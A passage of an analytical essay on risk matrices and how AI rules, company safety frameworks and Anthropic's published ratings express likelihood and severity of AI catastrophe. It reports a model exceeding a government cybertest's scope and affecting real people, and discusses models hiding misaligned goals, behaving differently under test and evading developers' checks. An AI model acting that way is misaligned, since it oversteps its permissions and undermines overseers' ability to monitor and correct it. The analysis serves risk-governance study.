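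This is an extreme case, but it suggests that the gap between 40.3% and 34.7% is too small to show which method is better. Emert and colleagues don't choose between the methods either. They recommend combining them, using each for the failures it controls best, which seems sensible even without the totals.

### Splitting a hazard

Totals matter even to a company that never calculates a score, because the rating of a hazard depends on how much the assessor includes in it. Suppose a warehouse has ten battery chargers, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of starting a fire that kills someone. Here are the ratings with the Department of Defense's example probabilities and matrix:

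| What the assessor rates | Yearly probability | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fatal fire from any charger | About 0.5% | Occasional | High |
| A fatal fire from one charger | 0.05% | Remote | Serious, ten times |

If the company accepts Serious risks but not High ones, listing the chargers separately turns one unacceptable risk into ten acceptable ones, even though the workers are in the same danger. Splitting a loss can also lower its severity rating. A fire that destroys two $6 million buildings is "catastrophic" if counted as one loss but "critical" if each building is counted separately.

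Assessors can have honest reasons for splitting a hazard. Different causes often need different repairs, and a list that contains only "fire" is of little use to an engineer. But it is a mistake to judge each part against the same acceptance boundary as the whole hazard.

A numeric limit avoids this because, unlike a rating such as "Serious", it can be divided among the parts, as the British aviation authority did for Concorde. If the warehouse tolerated a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 for fatal charger fires, each of the ten chargers would get a limit of 1 in 10,000, and none of them would meet it.

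### Adding up accepted hazards

The same thing happens without any splitting when a site has many unrelated hazards. Suppose there are 200 of them, all independent, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of killing someone. A company that accepts every one of them individually faces this chance of at least one fatal accident in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years it is about 63%. Each hazard may still be worth accepting by itself, but whoever signs off the 200 ratings should know the total.

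A risk matrix can't give the total risk from several hazards, because it has no rule for adding two cells. Two "remote" hazards with probabilities of 0.0004 each add up to about 0.0008, which is still "remote", but two with probabilities of 0.0008 each add up to about 0.0016, which is "occasional". The combined rating depends on where each hazard lies within its category, which the individual ratings don't record.

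Taking the highest rating as the total doesn't work, because a site with one Serious hazard would get the same total as a site with 200. Adding scores also fails. On the tenfold scales above, ten hazards like B have a combined expected loss of $1,000, the same as hazard A alone. But B's summed score is 5, so ten of them total 50, compared with 6 for A. The scores are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the underlying quantities. This is correct for combining a hazard's probability with its loss, but the expected losses of separate hazards have to be added.

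Krisper lists several tests for a measure of risk, one of which is that doubling the risk should double the measure. Expected harm passes this test, and the expected harms of different hazards can be added even if the hazards are connected. For example, if all ten chargers came from one faulty batch and always failed together, the yearly chance of any fire would be 0.05% instead of 0.5%, but any fire would mean ten at once. The expected number of fires per year is 0.005 in both cases, so a company that is especially worried about large accidents needs to know more than the total.

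A company that has only ratings can still calculate a rough range for the expected number of accidents, provided that every category has a lower and an upper limit. It adds up the lower limits for all its hazards, then the upper limits. For 200 "remote" hazards, each with a likelihood between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year, the range is 0.0002 to 0.2 accidents a year. If the company tolerates 0.01, this range is too wide to show whether the total is acceptable, and the company needs numeric estimates, at least for the hazards that seem closest to 1 in 1,000.

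Any total also leaves out the hazards nobody listed. Shebl and colleagues compared 22 incidents that staff had reported with the lists of possible failures that two hospital teams had drawn up for a pair of antibiotics. Nine were of kinds neither team had identified, and seven of those were omitted doses.

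## What AI rules and company frameworks ask for

Developers of the most capable AI models now have legal duties in the EU and California to manage severe risks. The EU's rules let them state a risk in words, in a matrix or in numbers. Companies mostly decide whether to release a model based on its risk tier, a level of concern that depends mainly on what the model can do.

### The EU Code of Practice

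The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out, in numbered measures, what signatories have to do about safety and security.

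Under Measure 3.4, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the measure gives three examples of acceptable formats:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| A score in words | "moderate" or "critical" |
| A matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| A matrix in numbers | "X-Y%" probability, "X-Y EUR" damage |

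These formats give a regulator very different amounts of information. If a developer reports a 1 to 5% chance of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage, the regulator can work out an expected loss of €10 million to €500 million. The regulator can't do this with "unlikely" and "high", because the measure gives no range for either word. A reader who relied on the US intelligence scale would take "unlikely" to mean 20 to 45%. "Moderate" alone is even less useful, because it doesn't show whether the harm is small and likely or huge and rare.

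The measure doesn't set a time period either, so even a percentage could cover one year or the whole life of the model. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimation, but this seems unlikely to rule out a single-word estimate, since the same measure includes one as an example.

### Measurable tiers and a safety margin

Measure 4.1 covers the decision to accept a risk. For each systemic risk, a signatory has to define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers may also include other factors, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model hasn't yet reached. A signatory may use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the Code doesn't specifically list that risk.

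A developer could therefore satisfy both measures without comparing a probability with a limit. It must consider its risk estimate when it decides, but it can express that estimate as a word and define the tier entirely by capabilities.

Signatories must also justify how their tiers keep both each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable. This is difficult because tiers can't be added up, just as a company can't add up 200 "remote" hazards on a matrix. Tiers don't show how much overall risk a model poses if it is just below the limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control at the same time.

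The decision must include a safety margin that allows for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that people get around the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues require only that the margin be "appropriate", whereas engineers usually give a margin a size, such as requiring a bridge to hold twice its expected load. The developer chooses the margin and describes it in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

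One promising part of the margin is that signatories should consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, so a company that keeps underestimating its models ought to widen its margin. The Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and they may give time ranges or probability distributions. These forecasts are much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, because a company will probably find out within a few years whether it was right.

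If a risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

California's rules depend even more on what companies write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explain that the state's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. It's harder to show that a company has broken a vague framework, so the law may give developers a reason to avoid numbers in theirs.

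### Where company frameworks put severity and likelihood

Three frameworks from large developers show how companies handle the two axes of a risk matrix. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet the EU and Californian rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version.

| Company | Severity | Likelihood | What triggers action |
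|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | OpenAI estimates it but prints no scale or limit | The model reaches a higher capability tier |
| Google | "Significant" or "severe", without numbers | Google considers it after adding safeguards | The model reaches a "tracked" or "critical" capability level |
| Meta | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", for cyberattacks | The outcome must be "plausible" | The model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |

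OpenAI's definition would work well as the lower bound of a severity category, but it is only half of a numeric limit because it gives no probability. A model with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of contributing to 50 deaths and a model with a 1 in a million chance both pose some risk of severe harm. OpenAI's only further restriction is that the risks must be "foreseeable and material".

The company also still uses an older document, the Preparedness Framework. In the version that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, harm counted as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that the older document may use different definitions of catastrophic risk because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's evolving practices. The meaning of "severe" in an OpenAI report can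 therefore depend on which document the report refers to.

OpenAI's tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention |

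For tier 2, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is a good idea because a dangerous model could look harmless if OpenAI compared it with similar models already on the market.

OpenAI sets test scores in advance that may indicate a model has reached a new tier, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. As an example of a safety margin, it says it has treated models as being in a higher tier when it couldn't rule this out. This is cautious, but two people could still disagree about whether the same test results rule out the higher tier, much as trained analysts disagree about which risk matrix cell a hazard belongs in.

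Google's framework effectively has two severity categories. A model at a critical capability level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Tracked capability levels, added in version 3.1, cover harm that is significant but not severe. The framework doesn't define these categories with numbers, so it's unclear which would apply to an attack that killed 300 people.

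If a model reaches neither level, Google considers its risk acceptable. If it reaches one, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. This assessment can include how likely people are to misuse the model and to get around its protections. For release, Google requires the increase in the likelihood of harm to be at "an acceptable level", but doesn't specify what that level is.

When Google assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may also consider which other models are publicly available. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker protections, releasing another model adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for one release, but every developer can use it, so five companies could each accept a small added risk without anyone having accepted the total.

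Meta starts with outcomes and works backwards to the capabilities that could lead to them. To be in scope, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to such an outcome. It is "critical" risk if further development alone could contribute substantially, or if the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

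Some of Meta's triggers are numeric. For hacking, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it "high" and tests it on harder tasks. This first limit is stricter than it sounds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model needs only about a 13% chance per attempt to solve a challenge within ten attempts 75% of the time:

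1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

For biological weapons, Meta gives an example in which a model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in a test, and to at least 40% when the tester uses typical tricks to get around its safeguards. These limits are measurable, but they apply to test scores and don't show how likely an attack is. A model that met the second limit could still give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests in that test.

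At least two other companies use explicit likelihood scales. NVIDIA's risk score includes a frequency rating from 1 to 4, and Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from "low" to "very high". Cohere's approach is closest to an ordinary risk matrix. But Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models replicating themselves, partly because it considers studies of their likelihood immature. Its scale therefore doesn't cover some of the risks whose likelihood would be hardest to estimate.

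### Why a capability tier isn't a risk matrix

A capability tier requires a company to apply certain safeguards before it goes ahead if its model can do a certain thing. Unlike a matrix rating, the tier doesn't include a likelihood. A model's ability to help with an attack is only one of the factors that determine how likely the attack is.

Suppose two models are equally good at helping novices make a biological weapon, so they are in the same tier. The figures here are invented:

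| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A few hundred vetted laboratories | Anyone who downloads it |
| Serious attempts at misuse per year | 0.01 | 2 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the attempt then kills many people | 1% | 1% |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.00001 | 0.02 |

Model B is 2,000 times as dangerous as model A. On the Department of Defense's matrix, model A would be Serious ("remote" and "catastrophic") and model B would be High ("probable" and "catastrophic"). These tiers rank model B above model A but don't show how large the difference is.

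Companies do consider some of these differences at a later stage. Google and Meta both look at who will have access to a model and how well its safeguards work. But they then conclude only that the remaining risk is acceptable or, in Meta's case, that it is back to "moderate or lower". An outsider can't tell whether the company thinks the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 50 or 1 in 100,000.

Tiers also don't rank risks across different areas. OpenAI has a tier 2 for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the three are not necessarily equally dangerous. A company that allocated its safety budget in order of tier could easily misallocate it.

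In other ways, a tier is more useful than a matrix rating. A company can test whether a model finds serious software vulnerabilities before anyone gets hurt, and other testers can repeat the test, but the company may never find out whether its estimate of a catastrophe's probability was right. A good tier also specifies what has to happen next, while a red cell often means only that some action is needed. These advantages depend on precise wording, though, because "meaningful" help and a "substantial" contribution are as open to interpretation as "unlikely".

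### The developers' reasons

Google writes that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Meta also calls the evaluation of models a "nascent science" and notes that experts disagree considerably about how and when AI capabilities will develop. Meta prefers to start from outcomes because the catastrophes it wants to prevent are more stable than the abilities of any particular model.

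For loss of control, Meta looks at whether people could lose the ability to test a model before deployment or monitor it afterwards. It doesn't list the possible harms, since many may not be foreseeable. This approach tracks a precursor to harm, similar to counting falls from a platform when nobody has died yet.

OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting can bring out new abilities after its release. For harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, the company thinks monitoring a model in use may work better than testing it beforehand.

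These are good reasons not to publish a precise figure, but a company could publish a range as wide as its uncertainty requires. Google already expects to use "expert-driven estimates" for things its tests can't measure. If its experts think the chance of a serious attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, the public would learn more from that range than from the word "acceptable". Whether a company should also have to stay below a numeric limit is a separate question.

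Meta's "critical" threshold sensibly covers new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company can't bound with current methods. An assessor using an ordinary matrix would still have to pick a likelihood row for such a risk, and might well pick one that was too low.

Companies may also keep their frameworks vague to limit their liability. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal claims, but argue that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

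### A scheme with likelihood and severity bands

A much fuller approach exists, although it comes from researchers and not from a developer. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose proposal to use bands came up earlier in connection with logarithmic axes, adapted a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors first describe how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm, step by step, and then estimate each step. In a simple case, they would multiply three probabilities:

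P(harm) = P(model has the capability) × P(someone misuses it, if so) × P(harm follows, if so)

If the three values are 50%, 2% and 1%, multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000. The assessors choose a period in advance, such as one year or five. They also write down their evidence and assumptions, and if team members disagree widely, they must compare their reasons before settling on a rating.

The result goes into a matrix with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9. The columns here show the lowest number of deaths at each severity level:

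| Probability | 1 | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
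| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This approach avoids several problems with the frameworks above. Every likelihood level has numeric limits and examples, such as the yearly chance of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. The severity scale also goes high enough to distinguish a plane crash from a world war.

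The severity bands get wider towards the top. Each limit is the previous one multiplied by the next number in the Fibonacci sequence (21, 34, 55, 89, 144), with some rounding. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern to reflect how the effects of AI can cascade from local incidents to global ones. This causes a lot of range compression. Risk level 6 includes both a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths (5 expected deaths) and a chance of just under 1 in 1,000 of nearly 500 million deaths (almost 500,000 expected deaths).

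Rank reversals can also be large. A 0.09% chance of 400 million deaths gets level 6, with 360,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 500,000 chance of 600 million deaths gets level 7, with 1,200 expected deaths. Some extra weight for a global catastrophe is defensible, but a factor of 300 is a lot for two disasters so similar in size.

A few entries look like mistakes. The fourth severity level starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion in damage, but the levels on either side imply $10 million per death, which would make the damage figure $400 billion. The fourth level also requires 12 million people to lose their jobs for a year, while the fifth requires only 15,000. The likelihood scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so it has no level for a risk of one in a billion, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure. These problems are easy to fix, and the tool was still in early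 testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

The tool summarises an assessment by the highest risk level among its scenarios. This keeps the worst level visible but hides how many scenarios share it, so a second table counts the scenarios in each cell.

### How outside reviewers scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One area was risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. The reviewers argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implicit in its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily question it. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious if the company later relaxes its standards.

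Three criteria covered how the tolerance is defined. The first is a definition at least in words, the second is scenarios with numeric probabilities, and the third is numbers for both probability and severity.

| Company | In words | With probabilities | Fully numeric | Risk tolerance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
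| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The overall score also depends on how a company set its tolerance, such as whether it consulted the public or regulators. Only Google DeepMind got any credit for this.

The criteria clearly favour numbers. The three definitions have equal weight and together make up 80% of the score, so a company with a perfect verbal tolerance and a perfect process for choosing it would get only about 47% if it gave no probabilities. Someone who thinks that probabilities of AI catastrophes are meaningless will give little weight to the zeros in the third column.

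The scores in the first column are harder to dismiss, because that column requires no numbers. Only three companies scored 50% or more, and the median was 25%. xAI got 50% because it named a level of harm (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

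The scores involve a fair amount of judgment. Several researchers checked them and published their reasons, but they assessed only what companies promised in their frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework. Reviewers using other criteria have reached quite different results. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%.

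The review also predates the three frameworks compared above. Google's version 3.1 still doesn't put a number on "severe", so its score for defining a tolerance in words would probably stay low. Meta might score higher for numeric limits on how well its safeguards must work, where no company scored above 10%. Its new refusal rates of 80% and 40% are such limits, although Meta offers them only as an example.

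## Verbal risk levels in published reports on AI models

Some companies publish ratings of the risk from particular models, in addition to frameworks that describe how they plan to handle risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such ratings in words since October 2025. Its most closely watched rating covers the risk that misalignment, which here means a model doing something its developer would clearly object to, could contribute to a catastrophe.

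### Five ratings in thirteen months

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 that contribute to later catastrophic outcomes | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4.6, that raises the risk of later catastrophic outcomes | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview that contribute to later "significantly harmful" outcomes | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
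| August 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment, mainly in Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | "Low" |
| November 2026 | Unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.2 | "Low" |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, as practice for a requirement that the company's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic (2025) also applied that rating to Claude Opus 4.1, but not to two newer models. The February rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series that covers all the company's models, and the April rating comes from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Help Net Security, a security news site, reported the November rating.

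The scope of the threat also changed. In February, it included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. In April, Anthropic left out honest mistakes but widened the outcomes from catastrophic to significantly harmful. The first change lowers the risk and the second raises it, so "higher than for previous models" compares slightly different risks. An increase is still believable, because Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as much more capable than earlier models and says people let it work more independently.

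The February report rated three other dangers. Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For new kinds, it wrote "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In summary, it called all four risks "low". This is normal English, since anything very low is also low, but it means "low" can be either a level separate from "very low" or a label that covers both.

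Anthropic has itself confused "low" with "very low". In June 2026, it wrote in the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the document that accompanies a model's release, that alignment risk "remains" low. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match a later section of the card. Seven weeks later, the company deliberately changed the rating from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* treated the change as major news. Someone who had read only the uncorrected summary in June would have thought the rating was unchanged.

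### What the words refer to

In its summaries of the October, February and April findings, Anthropic gives no probability range for "low" or "very low". The definitions section of the August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers kinds of misalignment, such as "severe", "known" and "pervasive", but not levels of risk. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the definitions one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

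Severity isn't expressed as a number either. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It covers the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

One number does appear in both the February and April reports. Anthropic gives priority to cases where a model's actions could greatly increase the likelihood of a later global catastrophe, for example by half or more. This describes the size of the effect, not how likely it is, and turning it into an absolute risk requires two further estimates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model increases the likelihood of a catastrophe by half, and that the likelihood would otherwise be 2%. The model then adds:

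0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000. Someone who starts from a 20% chance of catastrophe gets 1 in 1,000, and someone who starts from 0.2% gets 1 in 100,000. Both could agree with everything Anthropic wrote about the model and still disagree by a factor of 100 about how much risk the model adds.

The summaries also leave out the time period each rating applies to. The August report covers events up to 15 July 2026, but that date only marks where the evidence ends. "Later catastrophic outcomes" could happen next year or in twenty years, and a rating might cover one year of using a model or all the consequences of building it.

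"Risk" may also mean different things in different reports. In April, Anthropic split it into the risk that the model attempts a harmful action and the risk that the attempt succeeds, which sound like two probabilities. In August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic defined risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards don't prevent. The February report is somewhere in between, since it rates "how high the risk in question is" but compares dangers by their expected harm in a footnote.

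The difference between probability and expected harm matters most for the worst outcomes. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people is a very low probability, but it means 80,000 expected deaths, which hardly anyone would call low. A reader who takes the April rating as a probability and the August rating as expected harm can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" was a one-step increase on a single scale.

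The risk ratings in the February report are also ambiguous. Anthropic promises to assess both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The summary table has only one rating for each danger, with no indication of which risk it describes. One company could add very little risk even if a whole industry behaving the same way would pose a large one.

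### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic raised the rating because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one incident, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a British government test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

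But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It chose "low" because it had become less certain. In September, Anthropic gave the same reason in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

Doubt about the analysis is a sound reason to raise a rating, since even a small chance that the analysis is badly wrong can outweigh a very low estimate. But readers can't tell from a single word how much of the rating reflects the estimate and how much reflects the doubt. The February rating for new kinds of weapons was clearer because it mentioned the uncertainty next to the word "low".

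Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report using internal documents and messages, and published the result. According to that review, the decision to make the change "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Without a numeric limit between "low" and "very low", it's hard to know what would have resolved the dispute. If "very low" had meant a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000, the two sides could at least have compared their estimates with the same number.

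Anthropic also found that its February assessment of chemical and biological weapons had overlooked a gap in its safeguards, and it now rates the risk at that time as "low" instead of "very low". Yet it says the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Both statements can be true if the new rating describes the danger while the gap was open and the second also reflects a later search, which found no clearly concerning misuse. Few companies would publish a correction like this, and it is one of the better reasons to trust Anthropic's other ratings.

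### Combining several verbal estimates

A reader can't work out an overall rating from an argument without combining the estimates in it. Suppose a harm requires three conditions, and each is "very unlikely" in the US intelligence sense, 5 to 20%, given that the ones before it hold. The lowest and highest probabilities of the harm are:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

The risk could be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 125, a factor of 64, so a company that tolerated a risk of 1 in 1,000 couldn't tell whether this one was acceptable. A fourth "very unlikely" condition would widen the range to a factor of 256. If "very unlikely" meant 0 to 10%, as the IPCC defines it, the risk with three conditions could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000.

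Multiplying the estimates is only correct if each one takes the earlier conditions into account. If someone estimated the three conditions separately and they all had the same cause, they could occur together up to 20% of the time, which is 25 times the highest figure above.

The first of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August argument is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's checks. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

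Suppose the overall risk is 1 in 10,000 if the first claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance that the claim is false, the lowest figure the US lexicon allows, the total is:

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021

That is about 1 in 480, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the claim is false. If "unlikely" means 2% rather than 20%, the total falls by a factor of seven, to about 1 in 3,400. Anthropic doesn't claim to use the US lexicon and may well mean something lower than 20%.

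The third claim combines estimates differently. Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four supporting claims that call it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These are four judgments about the same thing from different evidence, so multiplying them would be wrong. Together they can still justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. Similarly, four doctors who each doubt that a patient has a disease are more convincing if they ran different tests than if they all looked at the same X-ray. The verbal ratings don't show how much the evidence overlaps, so the reader has to judge this from the full argument.

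Mowshowitz found an apparent contradiction in the overall risk rating. The eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" is a higher level than "very low", this claim alone makes the overall risk at least "low". The new rating would then have been justified even without the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

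This inconsistency may have arisen because Anthropic used "low" loosely in the eighth claim, as it did in the February summary. Or its arguments for "very low" may apply only to misalignment that arises by accident, which is how Mowshowitz seems to read them. If the claims had been stated as probability ranges, adding them up would have revealed the inconsistency.

### Agreement from outside reviewers

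METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. It accepted the rating each time but was more critical of the arguments for it.

| What METR reviewed | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible | Agrees | Doubts about some arguments and evidence |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Agrees | Significant issues |
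| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Agrees | Inadequate to support the rating |

METR (2025) restated the pilot's rating as "very low but not negligible" and explained it with the report's statement that the models do not pose a "significant risk", but neither term is defined.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* gave separate verdicts on the overall rating and on the claims behind it. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It also objected that Anthropic hadn't said even roughly how often misaligned behaviour would have to occur to indicate dangerous goals. METR considered this a minor issue, but it applies to the ratings generally, because observed frequencies can't be used to test a claim that is compatible with any frequency.

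METR defined its own grades more clearly. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, while a "critical" one is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. These definitions don't need numbers because the grades describe how a problem affects an argument. The same approach wouldn't work for "very low", which has to describe the size of a risk.

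The disagreement was greater for automated research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

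In its sabotage review, METR also relied on later evidence that people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence about what the model can do, but weak evidence about the probability of a rare catastrophe.

METR had access to unpublished material and agreed with Anthropic's ratings. This is reassuring, but the two may have had different probabilities in mind. If Anthropic thought the risk was 1 in 100,000 and METR thought it was 1 in 500, both could have agreed to "very low but not negligible", just as Kent's colleagues all agreed to "serious possibility". METR could have tested this by writing down a probability range before reading Anthropic's conclusion and asking Anthropic to write one down too.

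### What the ratings achieve

The ratings show that Anthropic considered the risk higher in April than in February, and higher again in August. The April wording is especially useful because it shows an increase within a level, which "very low" alone would have hidden. But the ratings don't show how large the increases were. The move to "low" could be a slight increase across an unstated limit or a hundredfold increase.

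The published arguments are probably more useful than the ratings. METR could find the miscounted survey answer, and Mowshowitz could question the eighth claim, only because Anthropic explained its reasoning. A probability of 1 in 50,000 with no explanation would have given them much less to examine, though a company could publish both a probability and an explanation.

The ratings don't work as limits. Bowman and colleagues said they were not arguing that the risk had met a level set in advance. In February, Anthropic judged that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", partly because the risks were low, but its summary doesn't give the level at which the work would fail. Anthropic kept releasing models after the rating rose to "low" in August. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated that rating in September, and the company released Mythos 5.2 in November, again at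 "low". If Anthropic has a limit, it is above "low", but outsiders don't know which rating would exceed it.

The capability tiers that companies use under the EU Code can also change between reports. In August, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of weapons from models that could "significantly help" certain attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but someone who compares only the reports' conclusions could miss that the threshold has changed.

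Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in cybersecurity. "Cannot rule out" is even vaguer than "low", since it fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% one, and it describes the model's capabilities rather than the likelihood of harm. OpenAI still acted on that judgment. A company that treats a model as dangerous until it can show otherwise doesn't need a precise probability to decide on a delay, though it will need a better estimate to decide when to end it.

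## Choosing between words, a matrix and numbers

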